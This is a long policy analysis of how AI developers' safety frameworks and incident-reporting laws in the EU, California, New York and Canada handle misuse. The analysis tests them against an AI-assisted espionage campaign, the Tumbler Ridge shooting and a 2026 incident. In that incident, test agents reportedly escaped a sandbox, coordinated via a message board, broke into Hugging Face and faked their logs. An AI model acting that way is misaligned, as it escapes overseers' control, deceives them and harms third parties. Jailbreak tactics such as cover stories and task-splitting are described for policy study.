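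### Which misuse the promises cover

Anthropic's voluntary policy has four capability thresholds, two of which mainly concern misuse by outsiders. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists able to develop a new weapon of this kind whose consequences would be at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

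The other two thresholds concern models that might sabotage their developer's work and models that can automate research. None of the four is specifically about helping users carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework does cover "cyber offense", so a promise about hackers is more likely to appear in that document, which California can enforce. Anthropic leaves less severe misuse to its Usage Policy, which its customers agree to.

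OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks the EU Code names. The framework divides cyber abilities into three tiers. A second-tier model removes bottlenecks that keep small organisations from attacking on a larger scale. A third-tier model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a single instruction.

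However, OpenAI's framework doesn't tie monitoring to any tier. The company promises only to tailor its safeguards to a model's capability and how it releases the model, so it's unclear whether a second-tier model gets more monitoring than a first-tier one, or how much more. Anthropic's policy is clearer because crossing the lower weapons threshold triggers a named set of protections.

OpenAI relies on monitoring more for manipulation than for any other risk. Its framework states that many manipulation risks, such as the use of a model in influence operations, are "best addressed" through measures like monitoring after release rather than tests before it. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company stopped specifically testing models for persuasive ability in April 2025, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category.

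This approach makes some sense, because a test can measure whether a model writes a persuasive article about a candidate, but not whether somebody will post 5,000 versions of it from fake accounts the week before an election. But if monitoring is the main safeguard, the framework should describe it in more detail here than anywhere else. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and gives no capability tiers for it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, so California may be unable to enforce what OpenAI promises about it. The EU Code is the stronger basis for holding the company to those promises.

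### What the companies promise to watch

Suppose a biology graduate with a paid account tells a chatbot that his homemade yoghurt keeps failing. He is really trying to grow a dangerous bacterium, and some of the advice helps him. The next day, software that rechecks old conversations flags this one.

Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers that guard against dangerous requests and must be at least as robust as the first ones the company used for this purpose. They also include tests by people who try to break the safeguards, rewards for outsiders who succeed, and threat intelligence (information about what attackers are doing). Anthropic uses these to keep assessing the threat from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

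Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now, but it may change the details. The promise doesn't expressly require Anthropic to recheck conversations after they end, which is how the yoghurt conversation was found. The policy mentions "quickly detecting and acting on Usage Policy violations" only in its recommendations for the whole industry. Those recommendations join detection and restrictions on how the model behaves with "and/or", so restrictions alone could be enough. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations for this threshold but doesn't guarantee that it will, because attackers keep adapting.

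The most detailed promise about logs in Anthropic's policy concerns the company's own work. As part of its plan for models that can automate AI research, Anthropic will collect logs of "all critical AI-development activities" and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models. The policy contains no similar promise about customers' conversations, perhaps because monitoring customers raises greater privacy concerns than monitoring the company's own systems.

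OpenAI lists more ways to find misuse. It uses classifiers, automated detection, human review, investigations after launch and threat intelligence. It may also learn of incidents from employees, user complaints, regulators, the press, or a review of activity on or off its platform. This list would cover both the yoghurt conversation and a forum post in which the graduate boasts about what he got the model to do.

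The wording mostly describes what OpenAI does now. The company "relies on" certain techniques and has "measures in place" to monitor for incidents. SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with its framework, so this description may bind it much as a promise would. But the description doesn't specify what share of conversations the classifiers scan, how soon a person must read a flagged one, or how long OpenAI keeps the records. OpenAI could halve its review team and still truthfully say that it relies on human review.

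### What happens after a finding

Once OpenAI identifies a possible incident, an internal response plan determines how staff assess its severity and whom they tell. Response teams then look for its root cause, scope and impact, and contain it if necessary. After the investigation, the company works on longer-term fixes and "may" write a retrospective to record what it has learned.

Neither company's document explains when the company will ban a user or call the police. OpenAI's comes closest, because staff must consider whether any outside contact is "advisable" even when no law requires a report, so they could call the police about the biology graduate but would not have to. If OpenAI determines that the law does require a report, it "will gather relevant information" and submit it by the deadline, which adds little to its existing legal duty.

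Google's wording on contact with authorities is weaker. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, quotes version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Under that version, Google "aim[s] to share relevant information" with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level (Google's term for an ability that could cause severe harm without safeguards) and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Because the clause applies only when the model itself is dangerous, Google could catch a user preparing an attack and have no reason under the clause to tell anyone.

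The institute also found no framework at Google for reporting serious incidents as of November 2025. Google may have changed the wording of its safety framework since then. Future AGI (2026), a software vendor, describes an April 2026 edition that adds capability levels meant to give earlier warning.

A finding of misuse should also make a developer reconsider whether its model is safe enough. OpenAI promises to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has become materially weaker. Its examples, which aren't exhaustive, are a change in the model's capabilities, a riskier use or integration, and a serious incident. They don't include near misses, which the EU Code lists. The promise applies only to models covered by the EU AI Act. Elsewhere, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests if a model's risk seems to have changed.

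Anthropic reconsiders risk mainly through its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months and which cover all its publicly available models. Each report must discuss how well the safeguards work, whether the remaining risk is justified and what Anthropic plans to monitor next. The company also promises an analysis between reports in certain cases involving a significantly more capable or riskier model, but the discovery that people are misusing an existing model doesn't trigger one.

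This can delay public disclosure by more than six months. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 August 2027 that covers events up to 2 July, the earliest cutoff the policy allows. If staff discover on 10 July that people have been using a jailbreak to get help with weapons work, the report needn't include this. The next report is due by 1 February 2028, almost seven months after the discovery. Anthropic could fix the problem and disclose it much sooner, and the EU Code might require it to inform the AI Office.

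The main promises compare as follows:

| Company | What it promises | Operative words | When the promise applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protections against weapons misuse, including classifiers | "will maintain or improve" | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training |
| Anthropic | A public Risk Report | "will publish" | Every three to six months |
| OpenAI | Monitoring to find out whether a model needs more safeguards | "rely on" | After launch, with no capability level specified |
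| OpenAI | An updated Model Report | "will update […] as appropriate" | Reasonable grounds to believe the safety case is materially weaker, for models under the EU AI Act |
| OpenAI | Lighter tests of a released model | "may from time to time" | A new version, or reason to believe the risk has changed |
| Google | Information for governments | "aim to share" | A critical capability level that poses an unmitigated, material public risk |

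The companies also differ in who makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and a trust that helps oversee the company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes arrangements at other companies. A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions, and several internal councils at Google review plans for responding to a dangerous capability. Meta leaves release decisions to a leadership team whose membership is unclear. The institute found no oversight body in xAI's framework. These arrangements mostly concern models and releases, so they don't show who decides what to do about a particular user.

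### Threat reports and current practice

Developers sometimes publish what they have learned about misuse in threat reports. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google's January 2025 report *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* described how scammers and state-aligned groups had tried to use its Gemini model for deception, persuasion and cyber operations. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish threat reports occasionally.

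The public can learn more about misuse from threat reports than it will from California's incident reports, because threat reports include attempts that failed or caused too little harm to be reportable. But the company chooses which cases to include, so readers can't work out how common misuse is or how much of it the company misses. Neither Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to publishing threat reports, so either company could stop without violating its framework.

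System cards are less useful for this purpose because they are published when a model is released. These technical documents describe the model's capabilities, the tests it went through and the developer's assessment of its risks. They can explain how the developer intends to monitor misuse, but they can't report what monitoring finds after release. Anthropic's Risk Reports could fill this gap because they don't depend on a new release.

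Companies sometimes describe their monitoring more fully outside their frameworks. Anthropic (2026) still hosts a "non-binding" description from October 2024 of the safeguards it was then planning. Classifiers would score a user's request and the model's answer while the model was still writing it. Slower classifiers would examine the exchange afterwards. A model that uses little compute would scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. If a new jailbreak turned up, staff would retrain the classifiers to recognise it. Human reviewers would handle cases that needed judgement.

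Under that design, the slower classifiers could have caught the yoghurt conversation even if the faster ones missed it. The description gives a much better idea of how monitoring works than the current policy does, but Anthropic made clear that it wasn't a commitment, and the models it names as examples are long out of date.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Completing the report met one of the company's published safety goals but didn't commit it to keeping data for longer.

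OpenAI made a broader claim on 18 November, when it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now monitors its frontier models in "most internal and external deployment settings". It claims complete coverage only for internal deployments where models use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The change followed the Hugging Face intrusion. The post is mainly about detecting unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

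Monitoring of this kind will catch some misuse, but it is aimed at deception by the model. When a criminal gets help by giving a false cover story, the model isn't deceiving anyone, and its reasoning may look entirely cooperative. To recognise the misuse, the monitor has to assess the user's intent as well as the model's behaviour, which would be hard in the yoghurt conversation.

### How the promises have changed

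Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The most important change came in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

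Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with a more conditional one. Anthropic now promises to delay development or deployment only in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

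The change affects how Anthropic might respond to what monitoring finds. If it found that users could reliably get past its weapons safeguards, and it had no quick fix, the old commitment would have given it a strong reason to withdraw the model until the safeguards worked. Under the new one, it could keep the model available if it concluded that the benefits justified the risk, and explain its reasoning in a Risk Report. It would still have to reconcile that decision with its promise not to weaken its current protections.

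OpenAI also made its policy depend partly on competitors. According to Fortune (2025), under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release anything above "medium risk".

That framework may soon change again. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement came after the intrusion and after OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework by the end of November.

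The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the newspaper is right, other staff may have taken over the team's work, so the report alone doesn't prove that OpenAI has weakened its monitoring.

Anthropic and OpenAI both make it fairly easy to follow changes to the text of their frameworks. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, along with a record of what changed. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats SB 53's 30-day limit for publishing material changes. Neither promise covers changes in practice that leave the wording the same.

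### Are the promises too vague?

Critics argue that the frameworks let developers decide too much for themselves. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version, praises its clearer structure but objects that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, meaning how well the safeguards must work, so it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) claimed instead that the update set stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk.

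The objection applies to monitoring too. The term "automated monitoring" covers both a classifier that catches 99% of weapons requests and one that catches 40%. A company could publish the results of tests in which its own staff pose as attackers, without revealing the prompts they used. Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the original ones partly meets the objection, because it sets a minimum that someone with access could test them against.

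Developers answer that detailed promises go out of date. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid", and it now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to show about the risk. For example, an early version of its policy required a full assessment every three months, which led staff to run frequent tests when they could have been improving them. Detailed promises about monitoring also go out of date, because attackers change their methods and a classifier that works now may be useless in three months.

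Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer pauses while the rest carry on, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against an unconditional promise to stop, but a much less convincing one against precise promises about monitoring, which a company can keep without falling far behind.

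Developers have a stronger case for flexibility in their monitoring methods than in basic service levels, such as how quickly they review flagged conversations. A company could change its classifiers every week and still promise that a trained person will read every conversation flagged for weapons work within 24 hours, that it will keep those conversations for a year, and that it will produce a threat report every six months. It might need to revise these promises if the number of flags rose sharply, but it could explain the change at the time.

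Anthropic has accepted part of the critics' case. When it released its Frontier Compliance Framework, it argued that SB 53 would stop companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified. The law can do this only for commitments specific enough that someone would notice a company abandoning them.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company short of computing power would have a reason to reduce that figure. OpenAI could probably scan less of its customers' traffic to save money without changing its Frontier Governance Framework, and so without having to announce the reduction.

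## Two cases of known misuse tested against the rules

In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group of hackers using its Claude model to break into companies and government agencies. Three months earlier, OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT user who went on to kill eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. Both companies detected the misuse themselves, so these cases are a good test of the rules on what a developer must do once it knows about misuse.

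### The espionage campaign

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms testing clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

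Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The model's reports also included passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, after the sustained activity triggered its detection systems. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities it didn't name. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic published its account of the campaign on 13 November.

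Of the laws compared here, only the EU's was already in force. The relevant deadline, set by the Code of Practice, is five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. If Anthropic detected the campaign on 15 September and confirmed the first break-in on 18 September, its initial report would have been due on 23 September, before the investigation ended and about seven weeks before the campaign became public.

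This deadline may not have bound Anthropic. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU duties, and Anthropic didn't say which version of Claude the hackers used or whether any victim was in Europe.

Spying is also hard to fit into the AI Act's list of harms, because copying a company's data may not injure anyone or damage anything. The closest match is probably a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which in the EU include data protection. Anthropic describes the model extracting users' account details from a database, but the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems counts such breaches only when they interfere with rights on a large scale. However, the Code's deadline expressly covers cyberattacks, so a similar campaign against European companies today, using a current model, would very probably be reportable.

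California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the campaign, so applying its test here is hypothetical. For a cyberattack, the test depends on whether there was "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a phrase that also appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Anthropic's own account could be quoted on both sides, since it describes intrusions "with minimal human oversight" but also "autonomous operations with human supervision". A developer could fairly argue that the oversight was meaningful because the human approvals, though brief, decided whether the attack went ahead.

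The campaign would fail the test even if nobody had supervised the model. No deaths or injuries are known, and the damage would have to exceed $1 billion in a single incident. Trade secrets can count as property, but it is unclear whether a company has suffered a "loss" when somebody copies its files and leaves the originals in place.

The category for models that deceive their developers doesn't cover this case, because the hackers deceived the model, and its false claims about passwords misled the hackers, not Anthropic. New York uses the same definitions, so its 72-hour deadline wouldn't have applied either, and the result in Illinois would presumably be the same. If the group repeated the campaign in 2027, all three states might learn of it from Anthropic's website.

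### The banned account at Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself, DW reported. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter of 26 February that an automated system had detected the attacker's account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Staff reviewed the account, banned it and considered whether to tell the police. The system had flagged it for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according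 to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI's threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". That wording comes from *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company. Edelson also repeats reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to call the police, but company leaders decided against it. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention a disagreement and says that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

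The word "imminent" makes this threshold hard to meet for an attack that is months away. The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who believed the user would eventually hurt somebody might not have referred her.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may never discuss the target, the means and the timing with a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

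In September 2026 the American magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were excerpts from the attacker's chats. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*, ChatGPT discussed how many people an attack in a crowded classroom might kill and advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid being flagged. OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment on the article.

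None of the instruments would have required OpenAI to report the account in June 2025, even if all of them had been in force. Nobody had yet suffered harm, so there was no serious incident under EU law and no critical safety incident under California or New York law. The states' 24-hour rule also requires a critical safety incident, so it would not have applied.

The EU rules might have required OpenAI to file a report after the shooting, because they cover even a single death that a model indirectly led to. O'Leary's letter alone gives little indication that ChatGPT contributed. If the published chats are genuine, the case for reporting is stronger, since a developer doesn't need proof that its model caused the harm. OpenAI would have had ten days to report after learning of the model's involvement. It could reply that the shooter would have carried out the same attack without the chatbot,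 or that the EU rules don't apply to a shooting in Canada.

SB 53 was in force by then, but the attack was far below its threshold. About 33 people were killed or injured, and the Act requires more than 50. Even with 60 victims, the shooting wouldn't have qualified, because a person carried it out without any of the weapons the Act lists.

### How Canada responded

Solomon summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. By late September the company had reviewed past cases and was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre, but his office told reporters it would be "premature" to call these steps sufficient. The Canadian AI Safety Institute was still reviewing OpenAI's practices.

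British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, alleging that the company should have warned the police (Bruno, 2026, *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*). Survivors and witnesses are suing too. These lawsuits could establish a duty to warn, which none of the AI laws contains, but no court has yet found OpenAI legally responsible.

The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also asked for changes to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to them. Robert Diab, a law professor, agreed that no change was needed, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). He expects a pending federal bill, C-34, to make such cases easier to argue in court by giving AI companies specific legal duties.

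The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot covered by the bill would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a person available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this "almost certainly" a response to Tumbler Ridge. But the duty depends on an expressed intention, so someone who presents a plan as a short story might not trigger it.

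The bill would not require the company to call the police. Companies would have to describe any protocols they have for escalating serious risks to the police and publish how often they use them, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. A new Digital Safety Commission could also issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. If the bill had been in force in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to disclose its referral protocol but could still have decided not to refer the account.

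Parliament had not passed the bill by late November. A House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November, and the bill must also pass the Senate, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). The bill leaves dozens of important questions to later regulations, as Geist noted in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). DLA Piper expects that some provisions may take years to come into force.

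### The results compared

The table treats every instrument as if it had been in force throughout and had covered the model involved.

| Instrument | Espionage campaign | Tumbler Ridge: account banned | Tumbler Ridge: after the attack | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably: AI Office, 5 days | No report due | Possibly: AI Office, 10 days | Harm that an incident "directly or indirectly leads to" |
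| California's SB 53 | No report due | No report due | No report due | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; the threshold of more than 50 casualties |
| New York's RAISE Act | No report due | No report due | No report due | The same oversight wording; "more than fifty people" |
| Developers' frameworks | No promise to report beyond what the law requires | Police contact optional at OpenAI | Police contact optional at OpenAI | OpenAI considers whether outside contact is "advisable" |
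| Canada's Bill C-34 (not yet law) | No report due | No report due, but any police referral protocol must be public | No report due | Companies must describe "any protocols" for escalation |

Some serious misuse falls below every mandatory threshold:

- A user plans a killing with a model's help, and the developer bans the account before anyone gets hurt.
- A user obtains working instructions for a biological weapon but hasn't used them.
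- Hackers use a model to attack 30 organisations and fail to get into any of them.

The EU Code might still require the developer to update its Model Report in response to the weapons instructions and the failed cyberattack, but probably not the planned killing, because an ordinary murder isn't one of the systemic risks the Code covers. The American thresholds also exclude much misuse that does cause harm, including both of the real cases.

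### Should developers have to report more?

The best argument for a lower threshold is that developers often have useful information before serious harm occurs. OpenAI's staff had read the attacker's conversations eight months before the shooting. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic warned that hackers were probably misusing other companies' models in similar ways, but it could see only how its own models were used. A regulator that received reports from every developer could check whether that was true and warn the other companies.

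Banning an account also does little to stop a determined person. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, the Tumbler Ridge attacker kept using ChatGPT through various accounts after the ban. OpenAI could close each account it found, but it would have had to rely on the police to visit her home. Bruno cautions against assuming that one report would have prevented the shooting, and nobody knows what the police would have done with it.

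Companies have good reasons not to report every disturbing conversation to the police. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts they will never act on, and novelists ask how murders are committed. According to Edelson, OpenAI said that frequent referrals could cause a young person "distress" if officers turned up unannounced. People who fear a police visit may also stop asking for help.

Police would also spend far more time on false alarms than a developer's reviewers would. If 300 million people used a chatbot and the developer wrongly referred one in every 100,000, officers would have about 3,000 innocent people to investigate, which would probably delay their response to some real threats.

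Fear of penalties could make this worse. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. The bill doesn't require companies to refer users to the police, but the worry is reasonable because a company will rarely get into trouble for referring too many.

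These objections are strongest against giving users' names to the police and much weaker against reporting misuse to a regulator. Anthropic could have described the espionage campaign to Cal OES within days without identifying any customer. The number of reports could also be manageable if the duty covers only cases that a developer has already investigated and confirmed. One index of security research lists 37 labels like GTG-1002 for Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. If each label stands for one group of users, there are few enough groups for a regulator to read a file on each.

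A report to a regulator might not have helped at Tumbler Ridge, because the AI Office and the American state offices mainly deal with companies, and someone would still have had to alert the RCMP. Threats to life therefore need a separate rule for contacting the police. The rule could cover credible threats of serious violence, even when an attack isn't imminent, and leave the decision to a trained person. It would still miss some attackers and send officers to some innocent people's homes, but a public body could check how often each happened. Bruno objected to OpenAI's private threshold because nobody outside the company could examine it.

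## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a test of the reporting rules

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking anyone. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet and went to Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, summarized reports by OpenAI and METR and wrote that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left each other notes, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face detected and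 stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

Nobody misused a model here, but officials had to apply the same definitions that decide whether a user's cyberattack is reportable.

### Why California did not require a report

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In the quoted remarks, neither of them said which part of the definition the attack failed to meet.

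*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether the intrusion fits any of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require harm that didn't happen, since the attack injured nobody and the financial losses were limited. The remaining kind, in which a model deceives its developer, has three elements.

The first is the deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's report came out in late August, after Snow had spoken, and the faked logs make deception much easier to argue.

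The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as excluding tests like OpenAI's. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether models would deceive their developer or attack a real company.

Finally, the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible damage somewhat, and a break-in with limited losses is far less serious than mass casualties. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks as one kind of conduct, and 700 agents had just carried one out. The Act doesn't specify a baseline for the increase, so OpenAI could reply that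 the attack only revealed abilities its models already had.

Cal OES's conclusion is therefore defensible, but it depends on a judgement that the developer makes first, usually in private. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need to investigate before it can tell whether an event involved deception or increased risk, even though reports are meant to produce that kind of information.

The gap is partly deliberate. While SB 53 was before the legislature, amendments narrowed some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). This limit also excludes most failed attacks by users.

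Cal OES might still have learned something from developers' regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, but developers have to summarise only the assessments they carry out. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments without setting minimum requirements for them gives companies a reason to do fewer assessments or do them badly.

Even a mandatory report would have left a lot out. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how OpenAI detected the breach, how long detection took, and whether it should have recognized the risk from earlier incidents. None of this is among the four items that SB 53 requires in a report.

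The voluntary inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research also had gaps. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Those would be among the first things a regulator needed to know in a misuse case.

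### Whether the EU rules applied

On 23 July, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received a notification from OpenAI, and he described "good cooperation" with the company, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice* quotes an EU official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 tests and found that three versions of Claude had got into three organisations' systems.

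OpenAI may have met the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. If OpenAI first made the connection after Hugging Face's announcement, a notification before 21 July was in time. It is less clear whether the notification counted as the initial report the Code requires. At the end of July, the officials were still considering whether to follow "a more formal procedure".

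In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applied, because it has an exemption for research and at least one of the models was unreleased. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to lead to legal disputes. The exemption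 matters less for misuse, because outsiders mostly use models that are already on the market.

The other dispute is about harm, and it affects misuse directly. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, argue that the intrusion may fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident because it caused none of the listed harms. They add that Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding.

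Bastians and Herbosch, by contrast, consider this intrusion reportable, though they think a future one might not be. The guidelines and the Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches both support reporting this one. The agents also succeeded in breaking into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials. A company would have a stronger argument against reporting if its agents, or a criminal using its model, had tried to enter a system and failed.

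OpenAI filed an incident report about the agents that used a German wiki as a message board, but not about a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presents the missing report as a breach of the rules in its headline, but acknowledges in the article that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

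### A month's delay in Australia

OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company told the Australian government on 10 September. Fischer and Presta put the delay at a month and report that OpenAI sent the news to an email inbox for the general public. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, without waiting to finish its internal investigation.

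It is unclear whether Australian law required OpenAI to tell the government anything. California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report, for the same reasons as in the Hugging Face case. The EU Code's five-day limit would have expired more than three weeks before the email. But if the agent had escaped from a test, then on the Commission official's reading, the AI Act would cover the incident only if it affected the EU market, and an incident involving an Australian government website probably didn't.

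Data breach laws may not help either. KQED points out that California's, for example, requires a company to disclose that it has been hacked. That puts the duty on the victim, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

Google took even longer to disclose a similar event. According to Fischer and Presta, its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

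A developer investigating misuse can also be tempted to delay reporting until it has all the facts. When a full report would slow down the response, Arnold and Llerena suggest staged reporting, much like the EU Code's. The company would first send a simple notice, then give details once it has resolved the incident.

### GovAI's recommendations

In September, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* made seven recommendations for the US state laws and the EU rules. The brief responds mainly to incidents in which agents acted on their own, but most of its recommendations would also improve the reporting of misuse:

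| Recommendation | Likely effect on the reporting of misuse |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Large: it could cover users who got dangerous help but hadn't yet caused harm |
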